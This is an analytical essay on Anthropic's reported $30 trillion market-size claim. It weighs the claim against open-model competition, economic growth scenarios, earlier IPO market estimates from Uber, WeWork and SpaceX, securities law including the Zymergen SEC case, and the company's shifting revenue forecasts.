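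The widely circulated $450,000 figure leaves out most of what the model cost, including the staff, the earlier training runs and the much larger sum that Alibaba must have spent on Qwen. Even the $40 million leaves out the legal material, which Thomson Reuters built up over decades and few other companies could match. The project shows that a large publisher can make a specialised model cheaply. An ordinary manufacturer would find it much harder, though it could rent such a model. Thomson Reuters has begun talking to large law firms about direct access to Thomson, which would make the company a competitor of Anthropic as well as a customer.

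The evidence on quality is encouraging but comes mainly from the company. In *Thomson Reuters Built Its Own AI Model*, Hron and Schwarz (2026) reported in July that Thomson was competitive with Claude Opus 4.8 and ahead of the cheaper Claude Sonnet 5. LawSites described a later test that compared Thomson with Sonnet 5 and OpenAI's GPT 5.4 on legal research questions. When the models could use only the open web, Thomson did respectably but did not lead. It beat both rivals when all three could use Thomson Reuters' content, but only Thomson had trained with the company's own tools. Jonathan Choi, a law professor, tried the three systems on difficult questions from his corporate tax class. He found that all three answered correctly, and said he preferred Thomson's answers, partly for their links to treatises.

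Marcus contrasted the news with Anthropic's "fantasy" and prematurely described Thomson Reuters as the latest company to pull back on its use of Claude. In an interview relayed by The Next Web's *Thomson Reuters built its own model on a Chinese open base*, Hron said that CoCounsel still relied mostly on Claude and that the new model didn't replace the company's partnership with Anthropic, which it had expanded in May. The model was first used for a single feature that reviews large batches of documents.

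The trend is less favorable to Anthropic. Hron expects Thomson to take "a bigger and bigger share of the tokens" in CoCounsel. He compared paying an outside AI company to renting a house, which provides a roof but builds no equity. The Next Web noted that Harvey, which makes AI software for lawyers, had launched its own model, built on an open model from the Chinese laboratory Moonshot AI, one day before Thomson.

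Thomson first replaced frontier models in repetitive document review. Other companies will probably start there too, because a small specialised model can do this work well and the bills for frontier models are large. That would leave Anthropic with the harder tasks, where customers have more reason to pay for the best model. A total addressable market that counts all the work AI can do also includes document review, valued at the full wages of the people who do it.

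Anthropic's answer is to keep its models well ahead of the free ones. Customers have paid for that lead so far, but Anthropic has to renew it quickly. According to Armstrong, models less than six months old produced more than 80% of the company's third-quarter revenue. Ramp's data also suggest that customers are becoming choosier. The most expensive models from Anthropic and OpenAI accounted for 45% of token use in Ramp's September index, down from a peak of 53% in August but still higher than at the start of July. In *Anthropic IPO to pitch $30tn AI market to investors*, Wilson relayed Ramp's warning that the businesses spending the most on AI were putting more of their money into open-source models.

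The supply of free models isn't guaranteed either. Alibaba said in July that it wanted to charge its biggest users. In September, US agencies accused Alibaba, Moonshot and four other Chinese companies of copying abilities from American models on an industrial scale. A crackdown could slow the development of open models that depend on such copying. Thomson Reuters seems fairly well protected. Hron told LawSites that the company had changed its starting model close to half a dozen times as better ones appeared, so it could probably replace Qwen too.

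### Growth in Anthropic's economic scenarios

All the calculations so far take the economy at its present size. If AI made the economy much larger, $30 trillion would be a smaller part of it, and Hickey's comparison would lose more of its force. Two weeks after the Journal's article, Anthropic published research on how much growth AI might bring to the United States by 2030. It consists of the paper by Korinek and colleagues and an interactive guide, Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*

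The paper treats every job as a bundle of tasks. AI can help a worker do a task faster, or it can do the task alone, in which case the payment goes to the owners of machines instead of a worker. The model sorts occupations into two groups: cognitive work, such as management, law, sales and office jobs, which AI affects directly, and everything else. People who lose cognitive jobs must look for work in the other group, which takes time, so unemployment rises.

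Its three scenarios differ mainly in five assumptions about 2030: how many tasks AI can affect, how often people use it for them, how much it raises productivity, how often it works alone, and how many new tasks it creates for people.

| United States in 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all tasks AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| How often those tasks use AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
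| Share of all tasks done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity gain on those tasks | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI use with no worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks per 100 automated | 50 | 25 | 0 |
| **Resulting GDP, at 2025 prices** | $34.1 trillion | $36.3 trillion | $44.4 trillion |
| **Resulting labour share** | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| **Resulting unemployment** | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

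The paper works through the substantial scenario as an example. Workers receive 60% of income, AI can affect 30% of tasks, people use it for 40% of those, and the gain on each is 0.45 in logarithms, which is the 57% in the table. Multiplying the four gives the rise in productivity for the whole economy:

0.60 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45 ≈ 0.032, or about 3%

GDP rises more than this, by 8.3%, mainly because businesses respond by investing in more machines. In the model, 2030 GDP without AI is about $33.5 trillion.

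These are scenarios, not forecasts, and Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to them. The paper presents its authors' views, not necessarily Anthropic's. Peter McCrory, a co-author, described the scenarios as "not predetermined" in Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026). Anthropic says the extreme scenario would probably require AI that can improve itself.

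They also aren't the source of the $30 trillion, because they cover only the United States and estimate output, pay and employment, not what AI companies could sell. The guide says that all the tasks performed in the country created "over $30 trillion of value" in the past year, which a reader could easily mistake for Anthropic's market estimate. That number is US GDP, which includes the contribution of machines and software as well as people.

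Growth helps the claim by making $30 trillion a smaller share of US GDP, 68% in the extreme scenario compared with 92% now. But almost all the extra income would go to the owners of capital. Total pay would be only 0.5% higher than without AI, and total pay for cognitive workers would be 31% lower. This weakens the claim because the wages counted in the labour-value method would fall as AI spread, and so would the most an employer would pay for AI.

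The paper's equations also allow a rough estimate of what businesses would pay for the work that AI does alone. In the extreme scenario, it comes to about 12% of US GDP, or $5.2 trillion a year, which AI companies would have to share with chip makers, data-centre owners and power suppliers. The United States produces about 27% of the world's GDP, so if AI spread as far everywhere else, the worldwide total would be roughly $19 trillion, more than a third below Anthropic's reported figure. This doesn't prove the claim wrong, because a TAM includes all the work AI could do, while the scenario includes only what it does by 2030. But Anthropic's market would be larger than anything its own economists described for this decade.

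Some economists consider even the extreme scenario implausible. In an essay that Nolan summarised, Ben Moll, who commented on an early version of the paper, and Alex Imas dismissed predictions of double-digit growth within the next decade. Moll thinks AI would have to spread through the economy far faster than earlier technologies, people would have to keep buying whatever it made cheap, and total demand would have to absorb the new output. The world would also have to avoid a major AI-related cyber incident, and AI would have to begin improving itself.

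Nolan raised a related problem, which is that the model calculates how much the economy could produce but not whether people could afford to buy it. People who lose their jobs usually spend less, and that could slow growth in the scenario where AI replaces the most workers. By contrast, Anthropic reports that more than one other reviewer thought the model underestimated how much AI could speed up technological progress.

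### Small investors and professionals

Hickey also accused Wall Street and Silicon Valley of using such "wild proclamations" to take money from "unwitting 'investors'" before the market collapsed. Marcus agreed that such investors would lose, and said pension funds would too. The accusation is about how people use the number, so it could be fair even if the addressable market were worth $30 trillion.

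Brunicki told Nolan that professional investors would treat the TAM as a kind of mission statement and build their own models of Anthropic's cash flow from its current markets, its contracts and the products it planned to release soon. He thought small investors were more likely to take the number at face value, because it is "headline-grabbing" and many of them don't build spreadsheets. He was predicting how investors would react and had no survey to support it. At least some of the public was unimpressed. Sahoo quotes a popular post that summed up Anthropic's pitch as "they're selling a country."

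A huge TAM can mislead investors even if none of them believes it literally. Sahoo describes how it changes the question they ask. An investor who wonders whether Anthropic can grow tenfold in two years will start examining the assumptions, but winning two-thirds of 1% of an enormous market sounds easy. His "tenfold" is too high, since the 2028 forecast was about three times the July run rate, but he is right about the framing, because revenue can be hard to win even when it is a tiny share of the market.

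Marcus's mention of pension funds complicates Brunicki's division. Pension funds employ professionals, but many also hold index funds, which buy a company's shares because it has joined an index, without judging its prospects. Sahoo told readers they would probably be able to own Anthropic through such funds. Savers could therefore lose money if Anthropic's shares were overpriced, even if they had never heard of its TAM.

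Other writers saw a legitimate use for the number. The Next Web read it as a statement that Anthropic sees its business as selling finished work, not software. That is useful to an investor who wants to know whether the company plans to stop at coding tools. Wilson, who writes for customers of the broker Saxo, made the same point as Reuters about heavy spending and added that a large TAM "helps justify" the company's revenue forecasts. That argument is weak, because a large market doesn't show that Anthropic will win any particular part of it. Saxo labels the article as marketing material.

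Investors who were enthusiastic about Anthropic made their case without the $30 trillion figure. Pauline Yang, a partner at Altimeter Capital, argued that large addressable markets could support several multi-trillion-dollar winners, according to an interview summarised in FindTube's *Both Anthropic and OpenAI can be multi-trillion-dollar winners over time*. Altimeter had led one of Anthropic's funding rounds, so it had money at stake. Hedge fund manager Alex Sacerdote was bullish on the basis of a market a sixtieth the size of the one Anthropic claimed. He thought AI coding could reach half a trillion dollars, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Veteran Hedge Fund Manager Anthropic Targets 500 Billion Market Opportunity* (2026).

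The venture capitalist Tunguz calculated, without using a market size, that Anthropic would need about $200 billion of yearly revenue to overtake the chip maker Nvidia as the world's most valuable company. He based this on Nvidia's shares being worth 22 times its yearly revenue. He thought Anthropic would take three years to get there if growth continued, four if it slowed steadily and seven if it quickly returned to normal. Critics can dispute the growth rate or the multiple, which is easier than disputing the value of all the work AI could do.

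These investors behaved much as Brunicki expected professionals to. Wilkins reported in October that some backers had begun to doubt the $2 trillion valuation after seeing Anthropic's latest financial results, which also largely fits Brunicki's expectation.

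## Comparing earlier market claims and the law that applies to them

Other companies presented IPO investors with very large market estimates before Anthropic did. In 2019, the ride-hailing company Uber claimed a market of about $6 trillion and the office-rental company WeWork claimed $3 trillion. SpaceX claimed $28.5 trillion in May 2026. Enough time has passed to see what became of Uber and WeWork, and the companies' filings show some of the arithmetic behind their claims.

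### Uber's trillions of miles

The $6 trillion covered only Uber's passenger business. In its final prospectus, Uber (2019) estimated that people in 175 countries travelled 11.9 trillion miles a year by car and public transport, and valued those miles at $5.7 trillion. Another 20 countries, where Uber held only minority stakes in local companies such as China's Didi, added about $0.5 trillion. Uber estimated the markets for meal delivery ($2.8 trillion) and freight ($3.8 trillion) separately. If it had added the three markets together, as SpaceX later did with its own, the total would have been above $12 trillion.

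The prospectus implies a price of about 63 cents a mile by car and 23 cents a mile by public transport. Uber's riders paid far more in 2018, spending $41.5 billion on about 26 billion miles, or $1.60 a mile. At that price the 11.9 trillion miles would have been worth $19 trillion, so Uber could have claimed much more than it did. But a commuter whose own car costs her 63 cents a mile won't pay $1.60 for every trip, so Uber would have had to cut its fares by more than half to win most of this market.

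Uber also kept only part of each fare, because most of it went to drivers. Its ride-hailing revenue in 2018 was $9.2 billion, or 22% of what riders paid. At that rate, even capturing the entire $5.7 trillion market would have brought Uber only about $1.3 trillion. The labour-value method has a similar weakness, since it counts wages rather than what an AI company could charge.

Uber also gave investors smaller market estimates. It put its "serviceable" market, meaning car trips under 30 miles in the 57 countries where it could operate fairly freely, at $2.5 trillion. Adding six countries where regulation held it back, including Germany and Japan, raised the estimate to $3.0 trillion. Uber said it didn't expect to win all the restaurant spending in its meal-delivery market, because people who eat out are often paying for the occasion as well as the food.

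Outside estimates differed even more. Morningstar expected the ride-sharing market outside China to reach $411 billion by 2023, about a fourteenth of Uber's figure. Goldman Sachs' *The Future of Mobility* (2019), published less than a month after the bank had helped to sell Uber's shares, put the market above $7 trillion but described the risks of owning companies in the business as significant. Morningstar assigned Uber a 30% share, which would have meant about $123 billion of fares in 2023. Riders spent about $69 billion on Uber trips that year, after a pandemic that no forecaster had allowed for.

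Uber sold its shares at $45 in its IPO, which valued the company at about $76 billion. The shares fell about 8% on the first day and were below $15 in March 2020. By the end of 2024 they had reached $60, a third above the IPO price, but the S&P 500 had roughly doubled in the same period.

Uber's business did better than its shares. Its revenue rose 37% to $4.1 billion in the last quarter of 2019, according to results carried by Collision Repair Magazine. Revenue in 2024 was $44 billion, almost four times the 2018 figure. Part of that increase came from an accounting change, because Uber began recording full fares in Britain as revenue in 2022. Riders' spending on trips, a cleaner measure, doubled to $83 billion over the same six years. By that measure, Uber's share of the $5.7 trillion market rose from 0.7% to 1.5%.

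### WeWork's office workers

WeWork took long leases on buildings and rented out desks and offices for short periods. In its August 2019 filing, it counted about 255 million potential members in 280 cities. A $3 trillion market would average almost $12,000 a year per potential member. WeWork's revenue in 2018 was $1.8 billion.

WeWork withdrew its offering in September 2019 after investors objected to its losses and its founder's control. It listed in October 2021 by merging with a shell company that was already on the stock exchange, so The Next Web was wrong to write that WeWork "never made it to market at all". The deal valued WeWork at about $9 billion, down from the $47 billion that private investors had accepted in early 2019. It filed for bankruptcy in November 2023.

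WeWork's revenue grew by more than three-quarters in four years, reaching $3.2 billion in 2022, while its shareholders lost almost everything. Companies did spend enormous sums on offices, but WeWork failed because its members paid it less than it spent on leases and other costs, which had nothing to do with the size of the market.

### SpaceX and the digital economy

In its S-1, published on 20 May 2026, SpaceX called its market the "largest actionable" one "in human history" (Fortune, 2026) and estimated it at $28.5 trillion. The company kept that estimate in *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1* (SpaceX, 2026), filed twelve days later. It assigned $370 billion to space, $1.6 trillion to internet and mobile connections, and $26.5 trillion to AI, including $22.7 trillion, or 80% of the total, for business applications. The estimate excluded China and Russia.

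SpaceX's revenue came from almost the opposite mix. In 2025 it earned $4.1 billion from space, $11.4 billion from connectivity and $3.2 billion from AI, a segment that also includes the social network X. Those revenues were 1.1% of the market it claimed for space, 0.7% for connectivity and about 0.01% for AI. SpaceX's market estimates were less than 200 times its revenue in the two established businesses, but more than 8,000 times its revenue in AI.

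Cape Fear Advisors, in *SpaceX's $28,500,000,000,000 TAM*, tried to reproduce each part of the estimate. About 1.75 billion households outside China and Russia, each paying $42 a month, come to $882 billion a year, close to SpaceX's $870 billion for home broadband. At $9.50 a month, 6.5 billion phones come to $741 billion a year, almost exactly SpaceX's mobile figure. These are an outsider's reconstructions, but they fit well and show that the assumptions were generous. The broadband figure is about twice the worldwide spending on fixed broadband that the research firm Omdia, one of SpaceX's own sources, forecasts for 2030. The mobile figure counts every phone as a customer for a service that SpaceX describes as a supplement to ordinary networks.

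Cape Fear Advisors traced SpaceX's $22.7 trillion figure to a measure of the whole digital economy, which is far broader than the market for business software. If that is right, SpaceX didn't start from wages. SpaceX's total is similar to Anthropic's, but the two companies seem to have counted different things, so neither figure supports the other. Cape Fear Advisors also noticed that SpaceX gave no year for its market and appeared to mix current prices with forecasts of computing demand in 2030.

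Before SpaceX's June offering, Aswath Damodaran told the Journal that the AI portion of the estimate was "reaching the end of what's plausible and pushing beyond", according to The Next Web. He wrote in *Change is easy, making money off change is difficult!* that the TAM in general had become a "gaming tool" for founders, venture capitalists and bankers. He accepted that the AI market could be very large, and his own high scenario exceeded $10 trillion, but he objected to people with shares to sell choosing the number.

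The Next Web observed that Anthropic's figure was $1.5 trillion above SpaceX's, but SpaceX's total includes rockets and broadband. Anthropic's figure exceeded the AI portion, which Damodaran was criticising, by at least $3.5 trillion. It exceeded the part for business applications, probably the closest match to "work that AI could complete", by more than $7 trillion.

SpaceX sold its shares at $135 in June, at a valuation of $1.77 trillion. The price rose at first, fell below $105 in early August and was back at around $135 by the end of the month. The Next Web treated this as evidence of what a TAM is worth. The evidence is weak because three months is a short time, a share price responds to everything investors learn about a company, and buyers at $135 may have ignored the $28.5 trillion TAM.

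### Captured shares on the same basis

In his article on Anthropic's claim, Sahoo wrote that Uber had forecast revenue equal to 0.19% of its market and SpaceX 0.07%, compared with about 0.65% for Anthropic. The prospectuses show that the Uber and SpaceX percentages are based on past revenue, not forecasts. Uber's 2018 revenue of $11.3 billion is 0.19% of $6 trillion, and SpaceX's 2025 revenue of $18.7 billion is 0.07% of $28.5 trillion. The 0.65% uses Anthropic's forecast for 2028. Comparing that forecast with the other companies' past revenue makes Anthropic's claim look the most modest of the three.

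A fair comparison requires Anthropic's full-year revenue for 2025. Its run rate reached about $9 billion at the end of the year after months of rapid growth, so its revenue for the year must have been lower. Anthropic therefore captured less than 0.03% of its claimed $30 trillion market, the smallest share of the four companies.

Using the last full year puts a company growing as fast as Anthropic at a disadvantage, since its revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was more than fourteen times that of a year earlier. The table therefore also takes each company's latest results before its claim and scales them up to a full year. Those results cover a quarter for three of the companies and a half-year for WeWork.

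| | Uber, 2019 | WeWork, 2019 | SpaceX, 2026 | Anthropic, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claimed market, per year | About $6 trillion | $3 trillion | $28.5 trillion | More than $30 trillion (reported) |
| What it counted | Miles travelled by car and public transport | Office space for potential members in 280 cities | Space, connectivity and AI | Work that AI could complete |
| Revenue in last full year | $11.3 billion | $1.8 billion | $18.7 billion | Under $9 billion |
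| **Captured share, last full year** | 0.19% | 0.06% | 0.07% | Under 0.03% |
| Latest results, scaled to a year | $12.3 billion | $3.1 billion | $18.8 billion | $46.4 billion |
| **Captured share, latest results** | 0.20% | 0.10% | 0.07% | About 0.15% |
| Later revenue | $44 billion in 2024 | $3.2 billion in 2022 | Too early to judge | Too early to judge |
| Later share price | $45 at IPO, $60 at end of 2024 | IPO withdrawn; listed 2021, bankrupt 2023 | $135 at IPO, about $135 in late August 2026 | Not yet listed in August 2026 |

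Anthropic's latest results move it from last to second in revenue as a share of claimed market. Uber's lead is partly overstated, because its revenue includes meals and freight while the $6 trillion doesn't. Ride-hailing revenue alone was 0.15% of that market in 2018. So although Anthropic's claim was extreme in dollars, by the summer of 2026 it was no more extreme relative to its sales than Uber's had been.

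The percentages still don't measure the same thing, since Uber's market consisted of fares, WeWork's of office costs and Anthropic's probably of wages. A company can also raise its captured share without changing its business, by defining its market more narrowly. For example, Uber's ride-hailing revenue was 0.31% of the narrower $3.0 trillion market it called serviceable in the near term.

### Whether large claims predict anything

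These cases can't settle whether large TAM claims predict later growth or returns. Uber quadrupled its revenue, but its first public shareholders earned poor returns for years. WeWork increased its sales and still went bankrupt. SpaceX has been public for only a few months, which is too short a time to judge. The three are also a poor sample, because journalists remember companies that made spectacular claims or did badly.

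A proper test would include every prospectus with a market estimate, even those of forgotten companies. It would divide each estimate by the company's revenue at the time, then compare the company's later growth and returns with those of similar companies that listed in the same year and claimed less. It would also have to account for age, because young companies have little revenue, which makes their ratios high even when their estimates are sensible, and they fail more often anyway.

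Nolan argues that internet companies in the dot-com boom also used an imagined future market to explain the gap between their valuations and performance. Nolan cites October 1999 figures for 199 internet stocks tracked by Mary Meeker, then an analyst at Morgan Stanley. Together, the companies were valued at $450 billion, with sales of $21 billion and losses of $6.2 billion. The figures don't show which companies made the largest claims, or whether those companies did worse than the rest.

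In *The Big Market Delusion* (2020), Bradford Cornell and Damodaran argue that a market that looks huge attracts many companies, and that investors in each one price its shares as if it will be among the winners. Each price can look reasonable alone even though the companies would together need more revenue than the market could supply. This explains how a market can be as big as promised and still disappoint most of its investors. The paper relies on reasoning and case histories, so it doesn't show that a large market estimate in a prospectus predicts poor returns. SpaceX and Anthropic both counted business uses of AI in their estimates, so they would be competing for some of the same customer spending.

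### Liability for a market estimate

Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 lets investors sue if a registration statement contained an untrue statement of a material fact when it took effect, or left out a fact needed to keep it from misleading them. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would consider it important. Investors don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them, or even that it was careless. The company's directors and the banks that sold the shares can defend themselves by showing that they investigated properly, but the company can't.

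Damages depend on how far the shares have fallen below the price the investor paid, excluding anything paid above the IPO price. Defendants can reduce the damages by proving that something other than the misleading statement caused the fall. If the shares have risen, an investor would usually have nothing to claim, however inaccurate the company's market estimate was.

Market estimates are also harder to challenge than statements of fact, because they are largely opinions. In *Omnicare* (2015), the Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion isn't an untrue statement of fact just because it turns out to be wrong. A company can still be liable if it doesn't believe its own estimate, or if it leaves out facts about the basis of the estimate and the omission would mislead a reasonable reader. For example, the words "we estimate" would not necessarily protect a company that put its market at $1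 billion without mentioning that its own sales staff had calculated a tenth of that.

Companies that are already public have another defence. In 1995 Congress created a safe harbour that protects many forward-looking statements from private lawsuits, for example when a forecast comes with meaningful warnings. The statute excludes statements made in connection with an initial public offering, so Uber, SpaceX and Anthropic could not rely on it for their prospectuses.

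Companies that made earlier market claims did have some limited legal protection. Under the "bespeaks caution" doctrine, courts may dismiss a claim about a forecast if the prospectus warned clearly enough of the specific risks. An older SEC rule also protects some projections in official filings if the company made them in good faith and on a reasonable basis. These defences apply to statements about the future, but a total addressable market (TAM) figure often describes the present. SpaceX, for example, wrote that its market "is $28.5 trillion", without naming a future year.

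SpaceX warned investors not to place "undue reliance" on its statements of market size, and listed the chance that its estimates "may prove to be inaccurate" among its risk factors. Such warnings help a company whose estimate turns out to be wrong, but they help much less if the company already knows the estimate is wrong, because a warning that something might happen can itself mislead if it has already happened.

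The law treats a number in a filing differently from one in a private pitch, but the difference is smaller than Sahoo and The Next Web suggested. Section 11 of the 1933 Act covers only the registration statement, so it would apply to a market estimate in a company's S-1 but not to one given only in a private meeting. However, the SEC treats test-the-waters presentations as offers of shares. A company that misleads investors in one can face a lawsuit under Section 12(a)(2) of the same act, as well as under the general rules against fraud.

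### The Zymergen case

The SEC can also act without waiting for investors to sue, and it has acted over a market estimate by Zymergen, a California biotechnology company that raised about $530 million in its April 2021 IPO. Zymergen had one product ready to sell, a clear film called Hyaline for touch sensors in electronic screens, and had not yet earned revenue from it. In its S-1, the company estimated that Hyaline's market in displays alone had been worth over $1 billion in 2020.

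The SEC (2024) described how the company arrived at that number. In January 2021, Zymergen's finance team estimated the size of several markets for display films and multiplied each by a price. More than 99% of the total came from two of these markets, rigid touch sensors and fingerprint readers built into screens. Zymergen had designed Hyaline for flexible and folding devices. Its sales team had already tried to sell the film in the other two markets and failed, because customers found it too expensive, unnecessary or both. At the end of 2020, none of the potential customers on the sales team's list was testing Hyaline for either use.

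The finance team also overestimated the price, assuming that Hyaline would sell for $100 per square metre in those two markets, where the leading films cost about $20. The sales team thought customers might pay $100 only in small specialist markets without a cheap, established rival. Changing the price to $20 would have cut the $1 billion estimate to roughly $200 million, even with the unsuitable markets left in.

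The sales team then made its own estimate, using realistic prices and leaving out the two markets, and got between $42 million and $100 million for 2021. It finished by mid-February, more than a month before Zymergen filed its S-1, but the company did not reconcile the two estimates or check whether the $1 billion figure was still accurate.

BCLP's *SEC penalizes company for "unsupported hype"* (2024), a law firm's summary of the case, stated that the finance team had not consulted the sales team. According to the SEC, however, the finance staff did consult their colleagues, but no one in sales reviewed the decision to include the two markets, and nothing the sales team had provided supported it. A company can therefore consult the right people and still lack a reasonable basis for its estimate.

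The case also concerned what Zymergen told research analysts. It gave them revenue projections that it called "conservative", although some were at least double the figures its sales team was most confident in. In May 2021 it told analysts that customer testing was going as expected, while important customers were delaying or dropping out. On 3 August it announced that it expected no product revenue that year, and its shares fell by about 76%. A competitor agreed to buy Zymergen in 2022 for about a tenth of its IPO valuation, and Zymergen filed for bankruptcy in October 2023.

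Zymergen settled in September 2024 without admitting or denying the findings and agreed to a $30 million civil penalty. The penalty covered all of this conduct, so how much of it was for the market estimate is unknown. The SEC relied on Sections 17(a)(2) and 17(a)(3) of the 1933 Act, which require only negligence, so it didn't have to show that anyone at Zymergen intended to mislead.

Cooley PubCo (2024) quoted the director of the SEC's San Francisco office, who said that young companies raising money from the public must use "reasonable estimates of their market potential". It also cited a Bloomberg report that a federal court had allowed claims by Zymergen's investors to go ahead. The SEC's *Order Appointing Tax Administrator* (2026), dated 11 August, shows that the agency was still arranging the administration of its own Zymergen case two weeks before the Journal reported Anthropic's figure.

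### A large estimate and an unreasonable one

Sahoo pointed out that Anthropic's reported market was thirty thousand times the size of Zymergen's, and said he wasn't accusing Anthropic of anything. The ratio is correct but has no legal significance. The SEC objected to Zymergen's claim because people inside the company knew its film, Hyaline, didn't suit most of the market and couldn't command the assumed price. It didn't object to the size of the claim, and a billion dollars is an ordinary market for an industrial material. If Hyaline had suited rigid screens and customers had been willing to pay $100, the $1 billion figure could have been a fair estimate, even if Zymergen had never made a sale.

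Although Uber claimed a market 5,700 times larger than Zymergen's, its prospectus listed the miles and countries it counted and what it excluded. The claim implied a price of 63 cents a mile, well below the $1.60 Uber actually charged, but investors could work out that discrepancy with simple arithmetic.

The equivalent inputs in a labour-value estimate are the work that AI can do and the price of that work. Using full wages as the price could be reasonable if an AI company's prospectus makes clear that the estimate measures the value of the work. It would be harder to defend if the prospectus presented the same figure as revenue the company could collect while its own sales staff expected to charge a tenth as much. The SEC's findings concerned only Zymergen and don't suggest that Anthropic did anything wrong.

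## Setting the claim beside the revenue forecasts of August 2026

Eleven days before the Journal's article on the $30 trillion market, Wang reported that Anthropic was projecting revenue of roughly $190 billion to $200 billion in 2028, according to two people familiar with its finances. This projection mattered more to the share price than the market figure did, because Anthropic's bankers and prospective investors were using forecasts of this kind to value the shares.

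### Why bankers looked two years ahead

Bankers usually value an established company by its yearly profit, using the multiple that investors pay for similar companies. This didn't work for Anthropic, which expected its first quarterly operating profit, $559 million, in the second quarter of 2026. At that rate it would earn $2.2 billion a year, and a $2 trillion valuation would be almost 900 times that. Spending on computing, training and staff was holding profit down, and investors were betting that revenue would eventually outgrow that spending.

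For young software companies, bankers often use a multiple of revenue instead, dividing enterprise value (the value of the shares plus debt, minus cash) by a year's revenue. When a company grows this fast, the multiple depends heavily on which year they choose. Before adjusting for debt and cash, $2 trillion was 43 times Anthropic's run-rate revenue in May, 31 times its run rate at the end of July, and about 10 times its forecast for 2028.

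Wang's sources acknowledged that looking two years ahead was unusual, and attributed it to the speed of Anthropic's growth and the difficulty of finding benchmarks for a company still spending so much on infrastructure. Backers of Cerebras Systems, which makes AI chips, cited expected 2028 revenue before its IPO earlier in the year, and SpaceX's projections ran as far as 2029. These recent precedents show that investors will accept distant forecasts, but neither company has reached the years in question, so it is too early to know whether the resulting prices were right.

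The bankers were also considering Palantir, Cloudflare and SpaceX as comparisons. Palantir, a data-analysis company, traded at 53 times its expected 2026 revenue, while SpaceX and the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare both traded at 41.6 times. Anthropic's multiple of 10 looks very cheap beside these only because it uses 2028 revenue instead of 2026 revenue. Anthropic's multiple would be 33 using a rough estimate of $60 billion for its 2026 revenue. That is still lower than the other three, which were among the more expensive shares on the market. David Merkel, an investor quoted by Wang, thought Anthropic could get a $2 trillion valuation but wondered "if it would stay there over time."

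Nolan gave a similar amount with a later date, citing a "reported ambition" of nearly $200 billion a year in sales by the end of the decade, but she didn't name a source. She was writing twelve days after Wang, so this is probably the same forecast with a looser deadline. Sales would have to grow about 83% a year to get from $60 billion in 2026 to $200 billion in 2028, but about 35% a year to reach it in 2030. The earlier date has better support, since Wang had two sources for it.

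### How far the forecasts had moved

In February 2025, Anthropic expected 2027 revenue of $12 billion in its base case and $34.5 billion in its best case, according to Reuters' *Anthropic sees revenue potentially soaring to $34.5 billion in 2027* (2025). By November, TipRanks reported, its 2027 forecast was $38.9 billion, above February's best case. That same month, The Information (2025) reported that Anthropic projected $70 billion for 2028. Fortune (2025) treated the $70 billion as a run rate rather than a year's revenue. A run rate is a looser target because a company can reach it as late as the last month of the year.

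Anthropic raised its numbers again over the winter. In January 2026, The Information reported that it expected up to $18 billion in 2026 and $55 billion in 2027. Costs were rising even faster, and Anthropic put off the year in which it expected to generate cash from 2027 to 2028. Its most optimistic projection for 2029 was $148 billion, according to iTiger's *Claude and ClawdBot Ignite AI Agent Frenzy!*

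*Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* (Patience, 2026) cited the $70 billion projection for 2028 on 2 June, when it was still current. Ten weeks later the projection was $190–200 billion, nearly triple the company's known forecast from nine months earlier.

Anthropic's forecast also exceeded what investors had expected. Newcomer (2026), in *Coatue Projected $1.995 Trillion Valuation for Anthropic in 2030*, published slides that the investment firm Coatue had shown to prospective investors in January. Coatue, which co-led a funding round in Anthropic the next month, expected the company's revenue to reach $200 billion in 2031. By August, Anthropic was forecasting about the same amount for 2028.

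In June, Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the research firm PitchBook, published three scenarios for Anthropic's 2030 revenue in *Anthropic* (Rolfes, 2026). Revenue reaches $150–200 billion in the pessimistic case, $250–350 billion in the middle case and $400–500 billion in the optimistic case. Anthropic's own forecast for 2028 therefore matched the top of the pessimistic range that Rolfes, a fairly favourable outside analyst, gave for 2030.

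The fund manager Gavin Baker was more bullish. On a podcast on 27 June, he predicted that Anthropic's annualised revenue would be "well over $100 billion" at the end of 2026 and could reach $200–300 billion by 2028, according to Buntz (2026), in *Anthropic backers eye $2 trillion valuation. Its projected Q2 revenue was $10.9B*. Because these are run rates, the bottom of his 2028 range is slightly less ambitious than the company's forecast of full-year revenue, but the top is well above it. Buntz also cited a Financial Times report that Anthropic's investors expected a run rate of $100–120 billion by the end of 2026.

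*Anthropic 3Q26 Profit Over $1B* (Brookhart, Huang and Patel, 2026) describes a model by the research firm SemiAnalysis that estimates Anthropic's finances separately by product, price tier and type of customer, then adds the estimates together. A TAM estimate instead starts from everything customers might buy. In July the firm forecast a third-quarter profit of more than $1 billion and considered it possible, as a base case, that Anthropic would become the first company worth $6 trillion. That valuation depended on Anthropic continuing to execute well.

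| Forecast made | By | Target | Amount | Reported in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Anthropic | 2027 revenue | $12 billion; $34.5 billion at best | Reuters |
| November 2025 | Anthropic | 2026 revenue | $15.2 billion | TipRanks |
| November 2025 | Anthropic | 2027 revenue | $38.9 billion | TipRanks |
| November 2025 | Anthropic | 2028 revenue | $70 billion | The Information |
| January 2026 | Anthropic | 2026 revenue | Up to $18 billion | The Information |
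| January 2026 | Anthropic | 2027 revenue | $55 billion | The Information |
| January 2026 | Coatue, an investor | 2031 revenue | $200 billion | Newcomer |
| June 2026 | PitchBook, an outside research firm | 2026 revenue | $35–44 billion | Rolfes |
| June 2026 | PitchBook | 2030 revenue | $150–500 billion, across three scenarios | Rolfes |
| June 2026 | Gavin Baker, a fund manager | 2028 run rate | $200–300 billion | Buntz |
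| August 2026 | Anthropic's investors | Run rate at end of 2026 | $100–120 billion | Buntz |
| August 2026 | Anthropic | 2028 revenue | $190–200 billion | Wang |

By August, the forecasts for 2026 had turned out much too low. Anthropic took in about $16.2 billion in the first half of the year, nearly as much as it had expected in January for all of 2026. It made its early forecasts before demand for its coding agents took off, and the August forecast after the best half-year in its history, so the early underestimates aren't good evidence that the company forecasts cautiously or that $200 billion is a safe bet. A forecast that can nearly triple in nine months is very uncertain, and the next one could be too high.

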